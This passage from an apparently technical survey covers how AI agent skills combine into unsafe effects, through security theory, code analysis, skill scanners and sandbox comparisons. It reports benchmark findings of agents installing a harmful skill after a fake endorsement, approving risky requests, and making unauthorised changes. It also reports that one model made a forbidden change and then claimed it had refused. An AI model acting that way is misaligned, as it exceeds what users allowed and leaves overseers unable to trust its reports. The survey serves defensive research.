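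The paper also reports that 42.6 per cent of 900 recorded tool-use tasks from two benchmarks contained a joint dependency (95 per cent interval 39.4 to 45.8), meaning that some step needed two or more other things first. An example is booking a flight only after checking both the price and the visa rules. The figure supports the view that rules with several preconditions are common enough to matter, but it does not measure how many tasks were unsafe. One team labelled both benchmarks with the same procedure, and the results planned for two further benchmarks were still pending.

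### An older result about connected systems

Computer security researchers met a related problem in the 1980s, when they wanted to build systems that handled both secret and public information. Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined *non-interference*, a property that captures the idea that secrets should not leak. A system has this property if deleting all the secret inputs from a run leaves the public outputs unchanged.

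This definition suits systems whose outputs follow entirely from their inputs. For systems that can produce different outputs from the same inputs, researchers used a broader version, which requires that whatever a public user observes be compatible with every possible sequence of secret inputs. Daryl McCullough's *Specifications for Multi-Level Security and a Hook-Up Property* (1987) and *Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (1988) examined what happens when such systems are connected. According to *Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011), McCullough showed that a system can lack these properties even when each of its components has them.

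*Romulus, a Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment* (Brackin, Foley and colleagues, 1996), which McCullough co-wrote, gives a worked example. System A receives secret messages and can send its own at any time. At some point it sends a public "stop" signal, then publicly announces whether the total number of secret messages received and sent so far was odd or even. The announcement reveals nothing about what came in, because A may have sent an extra message that changed the count. System B is also secure on its own. It works the same way, except that it receives the stop signal instead of choosing when to send it.

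When A and B are connected, each receives the other's secret messages, and B also receives A's stop signal. Every message between them adds one to both counts. If no secret messages arrive from outside, the counts are equal and the announcements must match. So if A announces "odd" and B announces "even", a public observer can conclude that someone outside sent at least one secret message.

A list of capabilities would not reveal this leak. Both systems send and receive secret messages and make public announcements, and connecting them adds no new kind of operation. The leak comes from how their counts relate to each other.

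### When connected systems stay secure

McCullough's remedy was a stricter property called *restrictiveness*. A restrictive system must accept any input at any time. If two of its states look the same to a public user, they must respond in equivalent ways to equivalent inputs, produce equivalent public outputs and continue to look the same afterwards. System B fails this test because a secret message immediately before the stop signal changes what B announces, and B has no time to disguise the change. In *A hookup theorem for multilevel security*, McCullough (1990) states that a system built by connecting restrictive parts is itself restrictive.

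Brackin and colleagues note that restrictiveness and non-interference are the same property in the deterministic systems that Goguen and Meseguer considered. The failure therefore requires a system that can give different outputs for the same inputs, as language models usually can.

How the systems are connected also matters. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995), in *The composability of non-interference*, proved that non-interference survives when information flows only one way between systems, and gave a way to connect systems with feedback that preserves it. McLean (1994), in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets*, compared several security properties and found that most survived when one system fed into the next, but feedback often broke them. One property that survived both kinds of connection was *separability*, which requires the secret and public parts of a system to be independent.

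`share` passes an archive from `collect` to `upload` and nothing comes back to `collect`, so data in that part of the office chain flows one way. But the agent as a whole has feedback, because what one skill returns can lead the language model to call the same skill again. An auditor therefore cannot rely on the one-way result for an agent that chooses its own steps. A fixed script that passes data in one direction comes closer to meeting the condition, although each of its skills would still need to have the security property.

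### Counting risky pairs

Neither theorem shows how often real skills form dangerous combinations. Researchers had already faced that question with Android phones, where one app may be able to use another's permissions. *When Safe Skills Collide* cites COVERT, which introduced the analysis of permission leaks across apps, and MR-Droid, which later examined 11,996 apps and 13 million pairs. Android connects apps according to what their files declare, but in an agent a language model makes many of the connections, so the same pair of skills can behave differently under different models.

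The paper's measurement tool, SkillReact, applies the pairwise approach to skills from ClawHub. The researchers tried to download all 5,128 entries that their program had found and obtained 1,520. Software then assigned the eight capability labels by searching the skills' instructions and code for set patterns of text.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Skills labelled | 1,520 |
| Skills that broke none of the ten rules alone | 651 |
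| Possible pairs of those 651 skills | 211,575 |
| Pairs that broke a rule together | 47,075 (22.25%) |
| Flagged combinations that a human auditor upheld | 18.2% (95% interval 11.3 to 27.4%) |
| Projected share of all pairs with a real risk | 4.05% |

The 22.25 per cent is the scanner's raw output. Almost 72 per cent of the flagged pairs matched "data exfiltration". To find out how many flags deserved attention, the researchers drew 200 cases, 20 for each rule. Each case was a pair of skills and one rule they had broken. Two language models judged each case, then a human auditor made the final decision. A case counted as valid if both capabilities were real and the risk was plausible. The auditor did not have to show that an agent would cause the harm.

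Because a pair can break several rules, the 47,075 pairs produced 78,878 pair-rule hits. The researchers weighted each rule's results by its share of those hits to get an overall estimate of 18.2 per cent, which makes the estimate sensitive to a few decisions. For example, "Data exfiltration" accounted for 42.7 per cent of the hits, and the auditor upheld two of its 20 cases. Upholding one more would have raised the estimate by about two percentage points.

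The projected 4.05 per cent is 22.25 per cent multiplied by 18.2 per cent. This assumes that when a pair breaks several rules, the hits are either all valid or all invalid. Without that assumption, the researchers can say only that there are no more risky pairs than valid hits, which gives a ceiling of 6.78 per cent using the same estimate. They do not treat 4.05 per cent as a minimum, because the valid hits may be concentrated in fewer pairs.

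A set of 40 skills contains 780 pairs. If the skills resembled the 651 in the study, the scanner would flag about 174 pairs, of which about 32 would be worth acting on. That is a manageable number to review in one audit, but a flag would be a poor reason to interrupt a user each time.

### How reliable the labels and the audit are

The capability labels are the weakest part of the measurement. The researchers asked a language model to relabel 50 skills and compared its labels with the originals using Cohen's kappa, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The average kappa was 0.169. It was 0.50 for sending data but 0.03 for reading files, and these two capabilities account for most of the flags. One source of error is that the scanner responds to words in the documentation, so a skill whose description says "no API keys needed" can be labeled as using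 credentials.

The human audit corrects for some of these errors, but only one person did it, and that person saw both models' answers before deciding. The auditor upheld the models' shared answer in all 159 cases where they agreed. The models may have been right, or their answers may have influenced the auditor, and there was no second auditor for comparison. All 200 cases came from flagged pairs, so the audit shows how many flags were false alarms but not how many risky pairs the scanner missed. The pair count also leaves out the 869 skills that broke a rule on their own, although they could be dangerous in combination too.

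The researchers turned the method into a check that runs when someone installs a skill. It compares the union before and after installation. If the new skill completes a forbidden combination, the check blocks it or issues a warning, depending on how severe the combination is. A second mode lists each risky pair along with the text that led to its labels. Both modes take less than a millisecond on the full collection.

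The second mode matters because the first reports only combinations that are new to the library. Once the office has installed `collect` and `upload`, the library already matches "data exfiltration". Another skill that sends files out would trigger no new warning under that rule, even if it sent them somewhere far worse.

### Whether the combination causes the harm

SkillReact also tests what models do. The researchers gave models the text of real skills, directly asked for a harmful action that needed several capabilities, and recorded how far each model went. In nine trials each, Claude Haiku 4.5 issued commands for the whole action every time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused every time, and Claude Opus 4.7 issued only the first step in eight trials and refused in one.

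These results could suggest that a risky pair of skills led Haiku to cause harm. A control experiment tested the role of the skills more directly, using six models from other companies. The researchers kept the harmful request fixed and changed only the skills in each model's instructions. Each model answered three times per condition.

| Skills in the model's instructions | Replies that complied |
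|---|---|
| None | 17 of 18 |
| One skill from the risky pair | 12 of 18 |
| The other skill from the risky pair | 11 of 18 |
| An unrelated pair | 12 of 18 |
| The risky pair | 11 of 18 |

The models complied most often with no skills, and about as often with the risky pair as with an unrelated pair. With so few replies, a difference of one is too small to be meaningful. The drop from 17 to 11 or 12 is larger, but the experiment does not show why adding skills reduced compliance. The longer instructions may, for example, have distracted the models from the request.

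Because of the control result, these trials are not evidence that combining the skills caused the harm. The explicit request and the model's tendency to comply are enough to explain the behaviour. The 4.05 per cent therefore estimates only how many pairs of skills could plausibly cause harm if combined, and an agent may never combine them.

This result does not show that combinations are harmless. The six models in the control produced only text and had no tools, so the experiment could not show whether a skill gave them a new ability. The researchers also don't assume that the result applies to Haiku, which they did not include. Most importantly, the experiment used a harmful request, whereas in the office example someone asks for a weekly report and the open link appears because of how the skills fit together. A test of that kind of harm would keep an ordinary request fixed and vary the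 skills. Xie and colleagues do something closer to this in SCR-Bench, a benchmark covered with the methods for running skills together.

A list of skills can leave out an agent's built-in tools. In the experiment's trials with Claude models, the agent had a command line and a file reader whichever skills the researchers supplied. An agent with an unrestricted command line can already read files, send data and start programs before anyone installs a skill, so an auditor should include its built-in tools in the union. The check then flags such an agent even when its skill library is empty, and installing `collect` and `upload` adds nothing to the list of capabilities. Installing them does make those capabilities easier to combine, because a single call to `share` now does what previously took several separate decisions. The union is more informative for an agent that can act only through its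 skills, because removing `upload` and `weekly_report` would stop it from sending anything out.

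## Tracing effects through the code before it runs

The capability check ignores which skill calls which. If the skills are written as code, an auditor can read the calls and work out what each one may trigger. Examining code this way, without running it, is called *static analysis*. Static analysis of `weekly_report` lists the effects that the approval screen left out.

### From the calls to the effect set

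Suppose the office agent stored three of its skills like this:

```
def collect(folder):
    names = list_files(folder)
    return pack(folder, names)

def share(folder):
    archive = collect(folder)
    return upload(archive)

def weekly_report(team):
    link = share("/teams/" + team)
    send_email(team, link)
```

The analysis has four steps.

1. Build the *call graph*, a diagram with a point for every skill and primitive action and an arrow from each caller to whatever it calls. Here arrows run from `weekly_report` to `share` and `send_email`, from `share` to `collect` and `upload`, and from `collect` to `list_files` and `pack`.
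2. Give each primitive action an *effect label*. `pack` gets "archive" for the new file on disk, and `send_email` gets "email". The request inside `upload` gets both "copy" and "open link". Reading a folder is not an effect, since it changes and discloses nothing, but a "read" label is useful for working out which data a skill can send.
3. Pass the labels upward, so that each skill's set contains the labels of its own primitive actions and everything in the sets of the skills it calls.
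4. Compare the top-level skill's set with what the skill claims to do.

For a skill s that calls the skills c₁ to cₖ, step 3 computes

E(s) = L(s) ∪ E(c₁) ∪ … ∪ E(cₖ)

where L(s) holds the labels of the primitive actions that s performs itself. The auditor starts with skills that call no others and works up.

| Skill | Own labels, L | Full set, E |
|---|---|---|
| `list_files` | read | read |
| `collect` | read, archive | read, archive |
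| `upload` | copy, open link | copy, open link |
| `share` | none | read, archive, copy, open link |
| `weekly_report` | email | read, archive, copy, open link, email |

If the description of `weekly_report` is "emails the team its weekly report", it covers reading the folder and sending the email, but not the archive, the copy or the open link. The auditor still has to judge these three effects, since a leftover archive may be acceptable even when an open link to sales figures is not. NVIDIA's *Scan Agent Skills Before Installation*, a guide to the company's skill scanner, recommends either declaring extra capabilities like these or removing them from the code.

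Now suppose someone changes `upload` so that its links are private. Its label changes from "open link" to "private link", and the change passes up to `share` and then to `weekly_report`, whose set becomes read, archive, copy, private link and email. `list_files` and `collect` keep their sets because they never call `upload`. The change also affects every other skill that calls `upload` directly or indirectly, so a skill that uses `share` to send brochures to customers would now send links they can't open. If the storage service later makes links open again, the change is harder to notice because the code stays the same, and the sets for `upload`, `share` and `weekly_report` are wrong until someone corrects the label.

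Each set lists what a call *may* do. If `upload` created an open link only for large archives, the label would still appear in the set of every caller, because the analysis includes both branches of a condition. Loops can be treated like other code, since repeating a step adds no new label. If two skills call each other, the auditor starts from their own labels and repeats step 3 until a round adds no new labels.

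### Why summaries add up and verdicts do not

The auditor can compute the set for `share` from the sets for `collect` and `upload` without rereading their code. Every primitive action that `share` triggers happens in one of those two skills or in `share` itself, so the action's label is already in one of the sets. If these sets are complete, their union is complete too.

This information is lost if an auditor records only "safe" or "unsafe" for each skill. `list_files`, `collect` and `upload` may each pass alone, but `collect` is acceptable with `list_files` and not with `upload`. Spera's theorem about unsafe unions implies that verdicts on individual skills don't determine the verdict on their combination. An auditor should therefore store each skill's effect set and make a new judgement for each top-level skill.

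The union is also limited to labels that some primitive action already has. No single action in the office has the label "outsiders can read the sales figures". That effect depends on the open link leading to the same data that `collect` read. To catch it, the auditor can write a rule, as in the closure computation, or follow the data through the code.

### Effect systems and object capabilities

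Programming languages can do part of this work automatically. An ordinary function type describes only the function's inputs and outputs, but in a *type-and-effect system* it also lists the effects the function may have when it runs. The compiler infers these effects from the function's body and rejects the code if the declared type omits any.

John Lucassen and David Gifford set out such a system in *Polymorphic Effect Systems* (1988). They wanted to know which parts of a program could run in parallel without interfering with each other, so the effects they tracked were operations on regions of memory. "Polymorphic" means that a function's effects can depend on what it receives. For example, an office skill `every_friday(skill)` would have the effects of whichever skill it receives.

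*Object capabilities* limit the effects code can cause by controlling which objects it receives. In an ordinary Python program, any function can open a network connection. In an object-capability language, a function needs an object that allows this, and it can't create such an object from nothing. If the office gives `weekly_report` a mail object and read access to one folder, the skill can't upload anything. If the skill needs to share files, the office can give it a storage object that can only create private links.

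*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) combines the two ideas for code that agents write. It uses *capture checking*, an experimental Scala 3 feature that records in a value's type which capability objects the value can use. A function that takes text, writes to a file `f` and returns nothing has the type `String ->{f} Unit`. Without the `{f}`, the type describes a *pure* function, which holds no capabilities and so can't write a file or send a request.

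The TACIT system wraps secret data in a container called `Classified`. The agent can apply only pure functions to the contents, and the results stay in the container. Code that tries to send the contents over the network fails to compile. The compiler also rejects code that tries to keep a file-access object after the block that received it ends. A restricted "safe mode" bans features such as unchecked type casts and reflection, which could hide a capability from the type checker.

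The researchers tested TACIT on a software project that contained secret keys and documents. They ran 131 trials per model: 120 combined an ordinary task with hostile text, and 11 were direct requests for secrets. With the container, no secret appeared in the output of either Claude Sonnet 4.6 or MiniMax M2.5. Without it, Claude leaked secrets in two trials and MiniMax in 11. The test is evidence that the container protects data that someone has already marked as secret, but it doesn't cover unmarked data such as a sales folder.

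Writing typed code did little to reduce the agents' success rates. In simulated customer service, three models solved 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points more tasks with TACIT than with ordinary tool calls. On real software repairs, MiniMax solved 41.7 per cent of tasks with TACIT and 43.3 per cent without it.

The guarantee depends on the compiler, the runtime and the capability library being correct. The library is about 1,000 lines of Scala. If its storage object created open links that its author believed were private, every skill that used it would still compile. Odersky and colleagues also exclude timing leaks from the guarantee, so an agent could reveal one bit of a secret by making a computation take longer when the bit is 1.

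### Following data from source to sink

Calling `share` on the sales folder and on a brochure folder produces the same effect set. *Taint tracking* tells the two apart by labelling data at a *source*, following the label from step to step, and reporting when it reaches a *sink*, a point where data leaves or can do damage. For the sales folder, static taint tracking goes as follows:

1. `pack` reads files from the sales folder, so the archive gets the label "sales".
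2. `collect` returns the archive, and the label moves to the variable `archive` in `share`.
3. `share` passes the archive to `upload`.
4. `upload` sends it to the storage service, which is a sink, so the analysis reports a path from the sales folder to the service.

The analysis has to treat each call to `share` separately. If it merges them to save time, the "sales" label also reaches the brochure upload and causes a false alarm. The analysis can also lose the "sales" label when the storage service replies with a link, because nothing in the code connects that link to the sales figures. It then doesn't flag the email step. An auditor can fix this by adding a rule that a link gets the labels of whatever it opens.

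Data can leak without being copied. A skill that sends "good week" only when sales pass a million reveals whether they did, even though it never sends the figures. To catch this, an analysis must also track how data affects which steps run, and this adds more paths to check.

*Do Skill Descriptions Tell the Truth?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the approach to skills that combine a SKILL.md file with code. The paper's tool, SkillScope, searches the code for security-relevant operations, such as reading a key or sending a request. It then looks for paths between them, including across files, and gives the resulting graph to GPT-5 along with the skill's description. In the paper's example, the skill only reads files and runs a fixed analysis according to its description, but the code reads a secret key from the environment and sends a request to an outside address.

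SkillScope traces both the order in which steps can run and how data moves. A path from the key to the request may therefore mean only that the code can send the request after reading the key, not that the request contains the key.

The researchers ran the tool on 4,556 skills, and two of them independently reviewed every skill without seeing its output.

| Result | Skills |
|---|---|
| Flagged by SkillScope | 487 |
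| Flags that the reviewers confirmed | 413 (84.8%) |
| False alarms | 74 |
| Undisclosed behaviour that SkillScope missed | 15 of 428 |

The 428 skills make up 9.4 per cent of the collection. In about half of the confirmed cases, the code used a password or key that the description did not mention and sent it to an outside service. In another 91 cases, user input or local content could reach a system command.

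In 35 of the 74 false alarms, the description already covered the behaviour in more general terms. For example, SkillScope flagged a particular file path although the description mentioned processing local files. Fourteen of the 15 misses happened because the search rules did not match an operation, such as a request made through a software company's own library. When an operation is not labelled at the bottom of the graph, its label is also missing from every level above.

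The graph seems to help. On a sample of 300 skills with 38 real inconsistencies, GPT-5 missed two when it read the graph and eight when it read the raw code. The reviewers used the same categories and rules as the tool, so these figures measure agreement with the researchers' own criteria. The reviewers also agreed with the tool on all 1,106 skills whose descriptions it classed as merely less detailed than the code, which is surprisingly consistent for such a judgement.

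SkillScope connects files only within a single skill's folder, so the office agent's five skills would have to be combined in one folder before it could find the path from the sales folder to the storage service. Even then, it would not find the open link, which comes from the service's default setting.

### Checking a skill against its declaration

*Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) describes SkillFortify, a tool that compares the access a skill appears to need with the access it declares. It covers eight kinds of resource, including files, the network and the command line, and gives each an access level of none, read, write or admin. When it combines several operations, it keeps the highest level for each resource. A skill fails if it appears to need a higher level than it declares for any resource.

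Under this scheme, `collect` needs write access to files and `upload` needs write access to the network, so `share` needs both. Bhardwaj's rule for delegation leads to the same result by restricting the calling skill. A skill may pass on only access that it has itself declared, so `weekly_report` would have to declare everything that `upload` declares.

The labels are too broad to reveal the open link. Sending an email and uploading an archive both count as write access to the network, so a skill that declares the access it needs to send email has also declared the access it needs to upload an archive. Private and open links also get the same label. The admin level includes granting access to others, which would fit an open link, but none of the paper's inference rules assigns that level.

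Bhardwaj tested the tool on 540 generated skills, half of them malicious. It caught 250 of the 270 malicious ones and raised no false alarms. Eight of the 20 misses involved fake packages with the same name as an organisation's private package, which no tool can recognise from the skill alone. The harmless skills were designed to contain nothing suspicious, and Bhardwaj acknowledges that real harmless skills, which often run programs and use the network, would be a harder test.

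These results provide little evidence about tracing effects, because simple pattern matching found all 250 malicious skills, and a rule meant to follow data from one place to another found no others. The paper's introduction claims that this rule improved detection, but its experiment and abstract report no improvement. Bhardwaj also proves that a skill without violations stays within its declaration, but for the working tool, the proof covers only the operations that the tool can extract from the skill. The tool examines skills one at a time, and Bhardwaj leaves analyzing how they interact to future work.

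Skills made of written instructions usually have no declaration to check. *Skill-as-Pseudocode* (Li, Zang and colleagues, 2026) converts these instructions into *typed contracts*, which list when a procedure applies, its inputs and outputs, the conditions that must hold before and after it runs, and its side effects. This restores a place to declare effects, which the SKILL.md format lacks.

Their system groups similar passages from different skills, and a language model drafts a contract for each group. A fixed program then runs four checks:

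- whether the contract's wording matches the passages;
- whether the passages supply the inputs it needs;
- whether a call to the contract can replace the passages without breaking the document;
- whether any attached script contains a dangerous operation, such as deleting files in bulk or using the network without declaring it.

The system produced 80 accepted contracts from 500 skills. It rejected all 30 deliberately faulty contracts in a control test, but with so few controls the true error rate could be around 10 per cent. A language model reviewed 2,105 places where a contract seemed to replace a passage, and the system discarded 630 of them as false matches. An auditor who builds a call graph by matching similar text in written skills could likewise get many false arrows.

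In the main experiment, which measured success at simulated household tasks, the agent won 82 of 402 games with the converted skills and 47 with the originals. Li, Zang and colleagues did not test whether the lists of side effects were complete. Only 54 of the 500 skills included a script for the fourth check to examine, and none of the four checks compares a skill's list with its original text, so a contract for `upload` could omit the open link and still pass.

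### Where the code does not settle the answer

Some calls have no fixed target. A line such as `run_skill(name)` may get the name from a settings file or from the language model, so the auditor does not know where to draw the arrow. The cautious solution is to draw an arrow to every skill in the library, but then the caller's set contains every label, and the auditor is back to the union check. A short list of permitted names keeps the set small enough to be useful.

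The check can also happen after the code is written. In *LACUNA* (2026), a program contains gaps that a language model fills with code while the program is running. The compiler checks each piece before it runs, and the code may use only the capability objects available at that point in the program. If the code tries to return a file reader that would keep its access after the permitted block ends, the compiler rejects the code. This works for new code in a language with capture checking, but it does not predict which permitted action the model will choose.

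Shell commands, which programs build as text and pass to the operating system, are another gap. Suppose `pack` runs the command `"zip -r out.zip " + folder`. The analysis finds one call to the shell, but a folder name containing a semicolon and a second command could make the shell run both. SkillFortify does not analyse commands that a skill assembles at run time. TACIT can restrict which programs an agent starts, but its types don't control what those programs do. Odersky and colleagues recommend allowing only specific commands and adding a *sandbox*, an isolated environment that keeps code away from real systems. Without such limits, an accurate label for a shell call would have to include everything the account can do.

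When code calls an outside service, it shows the request but not what the service does with it. The labels for `upload` therefore have to come from the storage service's documentation or from a test, and they can become outdated. An auditor should record the source and date of each label and recheck the label when the service changes.

Written instructions may contain no code to trace. Of the 11,049 skills that He and colleagues identified for download, only 4,556 (41 per cent) had both a SKILL.md file and code in one of the four languages their tool could analyse. Contracts can record what written instructions tell the model to do, but they do not guarantee that the model will do only that.

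Even for ordinary code, no checker can always finish and always correctly answer whether a program will send data. If one existed, someone could write a program that runs the checker on its own code, sends a file if the answer is no, and stops without sending anything if the answer is yes. Either answer would be wrong. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved that the same limit applies to every property of what programs compute, except those that all programs have or none do. Tools can still give correct answers for most ordinary skills, but any tool that always finishes must sometimes raise a false alarm, miss something or answer "unknown".

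### False alarms and misses

A tool designed never to miss an effect will flag harmless skills, because it must assume the worst whenever the code is unclear. Avoiding false alarms requires ignoring weak evidence, so a tool designed for that will miss harmful skills. *SKILLLITE* (Ou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of error for several scanners for malicious skills.

Their own scanner, SkillLite, uses a language model small enough to run locally. Fixed programs first search the package for sensitive operations and hidden content. The model reads SKILL.md and lists the capabilities the skill's purpose would require. It then compares the programs' findings with that list and decides whether the skill is malicious. For example, network access would be expected in a skill that deploys software but suspicious in one that formats documents.

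The hardest test used 157 malicious skills from public collections and 299 harmless ones. The table gives the share of harmless skills each scanner flagged and the share of malicious skills it missed. "Static" scanners used fixed rules without a language model.

| Scanner | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| SkillWard | 0.3% | 92.9% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner, static | 4.4% | 92.8% |
| SkillLite | 4.8% | 26.3% |
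| NVIDIA SkillSpector, static | 13.7% | 84.1% |
| Tencent AI-Infra-Guard | 16.7% | 12.7% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner with a language model | 26.4% | 18.5% |

Adding a language model to Cisco's scanner cut its miss rate from 92.8 to 18.5 per cent but multiplied its false alarms by six. SkillLite had fewer misses and fewer false alarms than NVIDIA's static scanner, so better evidence can sometimes reduce both. Ou and colleagues ran the competing scanners themselves, using the same small model where possible. The products might do better with the larger models their makers intended.

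On another benchmark, SkillLite missed 3.9 per cent of malicious skills and flagged 5.0 per cent of harmless ones. Without the comparison with a skill's purpose, it missed 70.8 per cent and flagged 0.2 per cent. That comparison would clear `upload`, because uploading files is that skill's purpose.

The right balance also depends on how many skills someone has to check. Ou and colleagues cite a study that collected 98,380 public skills and confirmed 157 as malicious, or about 16 in every 10,000. If the tools' error rates held at that scale, SkillLite would find about 12 of the 16 malicious skills in every 10,000 and raise about 480 false alarms. SkillWard would raise only about 30 false alarms but find just one malicious skill. For a marketplace, 480 unnecessary reviews per 10,000 skills could be a serious burden. In an office library of 40 skills, SkillLite's false-alarm rate would mean about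 two extra reviews, so an auditor there can use a more sensitive tool.

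## Running skills together and recording what changes

An auditor can check whether strangers can open the link that `upload` creates by running the skill against a test account and trying the link from outside. Running skills also shows the effects of written instructions and of connections that form only in the model's context, but each run shows only what happened that time.

### Comparing the state before and after

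To find out what two skills do together, an auditor needs a sandbox that can return to a saved starting point, called a *snapshot*. The snapshot should include files, settings, mailboxes and the records of any outside service the skills use. The auditor gives the agent the same request with neither skill installed, with each skill alone, and with both. The auditor restores the snapshot before each run and records every difference from it afterwards.

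If Δ(A) stands for the changes after a run with only skill A, the changes that need both skills are

J(A, B) = Δ(A, B) − [Δ(none) ∪ Δ(A) ∪ Δ(B)]

Suppose the request is to share the sales folder. With only `upload` installed, the agent has no archive to send, so the auditor supplies a harmless one.

| Skills installed | Changes after the run |
|---|---|
| Neither | none |
| `collect` | an archive of the sales folder on disk |
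| `upload` | a copy of the test archive at the service; an open link to the test archive |
| Both | an archive of the sales folder on disk; a copy of it at the service; an open link to the sales figures |

The subtraction leaves the outside copy of the sales archive and the open link to the sales figures. The record has to include what each link opens. If the auditor wrote only "an open link", the matching entry from the run with `upload` alone would cancel it, and the comparison would miss the most important change.

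Restoring the snapshot matters for a similar reason. Otherwise, the archive from the second run would still be on disk in the third, and `upload` alone might appear to publish the sales figures. *Planarian* (2026) likewise argues that agents in general need separate branches of the environment's state so that side effects of an abandoned attempt do not affect the next one.

The last step is to attribute the remaining changes to a path. The link opens an archive that `collect` made and `upload` sent, so the path runs from `collect` to `upload`. The auditor can check this by changing one thing and repeating the combined run. If switching the service's default to private makes the open link disappear, the path depends on the open default as well as the two skills.

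Comparing final states misses any action that leaves no trace in the final state. If the agent deletes the link before the run ends, the storage service looks as it did at the start, although someone may have downloaded the figures while the link was active. The sandbox should therefore also log every write and every outgoing request.

### Which changes to look for

Checking only the parts of the system that the task mentions misses changes elsewhere, as Khurdi (2026) shows in *No Task Fails Every Time*. He ran agents on simulated customer-service and IT databases, starting each run with a freshly filled database, and compared its entire contents before and after the run, row by row. The comparison ignored columns that change by themselves, such as timestamps.

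In one task, the agent had to wait for a board's approval before changing an IT system. The benchmark's checker tested whether the agent had reopened an incident and whether the change still had the right status. Across all the published results, agents made 58 forbidden changes on this task. The checker rejected all 37 that altered the status but passed the other 21, which edited something else, such as the description or the closing notes.

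The agent's own account can be less reliable than a narrow checker. In 12 of 16 runs, Llama 3.3 70B made the forbidden change but reported that it had refused. Khurdi had expected other models to do the same, but they almost never did, so he withdrew the claim that this was general, under a rule he had set before the tests.

Other benchmarks check for a wider range of changes. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) compares the final records of a business system with a full expected state in each of 507 cases, so a duplicate record or a change to an unrelated object counts as an error. *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge that Reads the World* (2026) uses a second agent, which proposes conditions that would amount to harm and then inspects the environment for them. This could catch an open link that nobody had thought to list, but only if the second agent proposes checking for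 one.

A full comparison needs a rule for separating expected changes from the rest. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gives each task a list of the writes the user authorised. Any other successful write, apart from minor bookkeeping, counts as collateral damage, even if it does no harm. For `weekly_report("sales")`, the list might allow an email to the team and a private copy of the report, so the open link would be an unauthorised change.

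The researchers tested 11 models on 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks. The agent made at least one unauthorised write in 15.2 per cent of all runs and in 12.8 per cent of the runs that achieved the user's goal. Many of these came from ambiguous requests, where the agent should have asked a question and any write counted as unauthorised. On the 156 clear tasks, 4.1 per cent of successful runs included an unauthorised write.

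Unauthorised writes were about twice as common when the target belonged to a series or thread (22.1 per cent) or had related records in other tools (21.0 per cent) as when it stood alone (9.4 per cent). The published rates imply that without the ambiguous tasks, the figure is between about 7 and 9 per cent in every setting. Linked records therefore seem to have raised the rate mainly by leading models to guess when they should have asked.

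### Composition edges and path risk

None of these benchmarks compares skills run alone with the same skills run together. Xie and colleagues built SCR-Bench to do this (SCR stands for "skill composition risk"). They use the term *composition edge* for the kind of connection described earlier, in which one skill's output or side effect influences another. The edge from `collect` to `upload` carries the archive. Edges can also carry a recommendation or a sign of approval. The same two skills may have an edge in one task but not in another.

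A *path* is a sequence of skills joined by such edges. Its risk is

r = a × q

where a is the probability that the agent takes the path, and q is the probability of harm once it has. Suppose one folder in ten contains confidential data and the office agent has no `share` skill. If the model chooses to pack and upload a folder in one request out of five, then a = 0.2, q = 0.1 and r = 0.02. If the agent saves the routine as `share` and uses it for every request, a rises to 1 and r to 0.1. The risk is five times as high, although packing and uploading work exactly as before.

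SCR-Bench counts harmful outcomes over all trials, so its rates estimate r and do not separate a from q. A trial counts as harmful only if the state of the mock environment changes in the specified way, so a model that only describes a harmful action does not add to the count.

### Capability flow

In *capability flow*, one skill finds a target and another acts on it. Each of the 150 cases pairs a read-only discovery skill with a skill that can change something, such as access permissions, a device, a network setting or a schedule. Xie and colleagues ran every case five times under five conditions: a control, each skill alone, both skills with an ordinary task description, and both skills with an instruction to use one after the other. They tested nine models.

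The discovery skill alone never led to harm, and the acting skill alone led to harm in 1.4 per cent of trials. With both skills and an ordinary task description, the average rate of harm was 33.6 per cent. Telling the agent to use both skills raised the rate only to 35.9 per cent, so most of the harm did not depend on that instruction. The test is therefore closer to the office case than SkillReact's control experiment, which used an openly harmful request.

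The scoring accounts for part of the contrast with single skills. A trial counts only if the discovery skill finds a target and the acting skill then changes that same target. This rule excludes coincidences, but a run without one of the skills can hardly satisfy it. The low single-skill rates therefore do not show that the acting skill is harmless when a user names the target directly. The 33.6 per cent still measures how often models completed the chain when both skills were available.

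### Trust transfer

In *trust transfer*, a review skill endorses something, and the agent then treats a later action as safe. In this test, that action was installing a harmful skill from a simulated marketplace. Each of five models made 401 installation decisions without an endorsement and 401 with one. The average installation rate rose from 1.10 per cent without the endorsement to 83.89 per cent with it. Four models installed the harmful skill in more than 96 per cent of the endorsed trials, and Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 25.19 per cent.

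The result concerns a deliberately malicious skill, harmful by itself, that a mistaken review lets through. A person who relied on a wrong security report might install it too. The practical problem for an auditor is that the agent may trust the output of any skill labeled a security check as much as it would trust a real check.

### Authorization confusion

Xie and colleagues measured authorization confusion, in which a model mistakes findings for approval, by giving ten models 118 decisions about risky requests in areas such as finance, privacy and human resources. The models approved 15.7 per cent of the requests when given unrelated background text, 27.0 per cent when given an ordinary description of the task, and 34.0 per cent after a skill had given a strong assessment that fell short of formal approval.

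The rise from 15.7 to 27.0 per cent cannot be an effect of combining skills, because no skill had given the agent output in either condition. Yet the 71.8 per cent relative increase in the paper's abstract comes from this rise. Models may simply approve more often when they know what a request is about. The strong assessment added another seven percentage points, which is better evidence about the effect of combining skills.

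A fourth condition, available for 52 of the cases, supports the same conclusion. In this condition, a skill reported plain findings without any hint of approval. The models approved 18.4 per cent of the requests, compared with 14.6 per cent for unrelated text, 35.1 per cent for the task description and 39.6 per cent for the strong assessment. So plain findings from another skill had little effect, and the wording of its output mattered a great deal.

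### What the averages conceal

The next table gives the rate of harmful outcomes for each model, in per cent. Arrows point from the control value to the value in the combined condition. For authorization confusion, the values are for unrelated text, the task description and the strong assessment.

| Model | Capability flow, acting skill alone → both | Trust transfer | Authorization confusion |
|---|---|---|---|
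| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.2 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 100.0 | 8.7 → 9.6 → 13.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.7 → 1.3 | 0.0 → 25.2 | 2.0 → 10.0 → 17.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2 → 4.4 | 0.0 → 96.5 | 9.5 → 7.1 → 7.3 |
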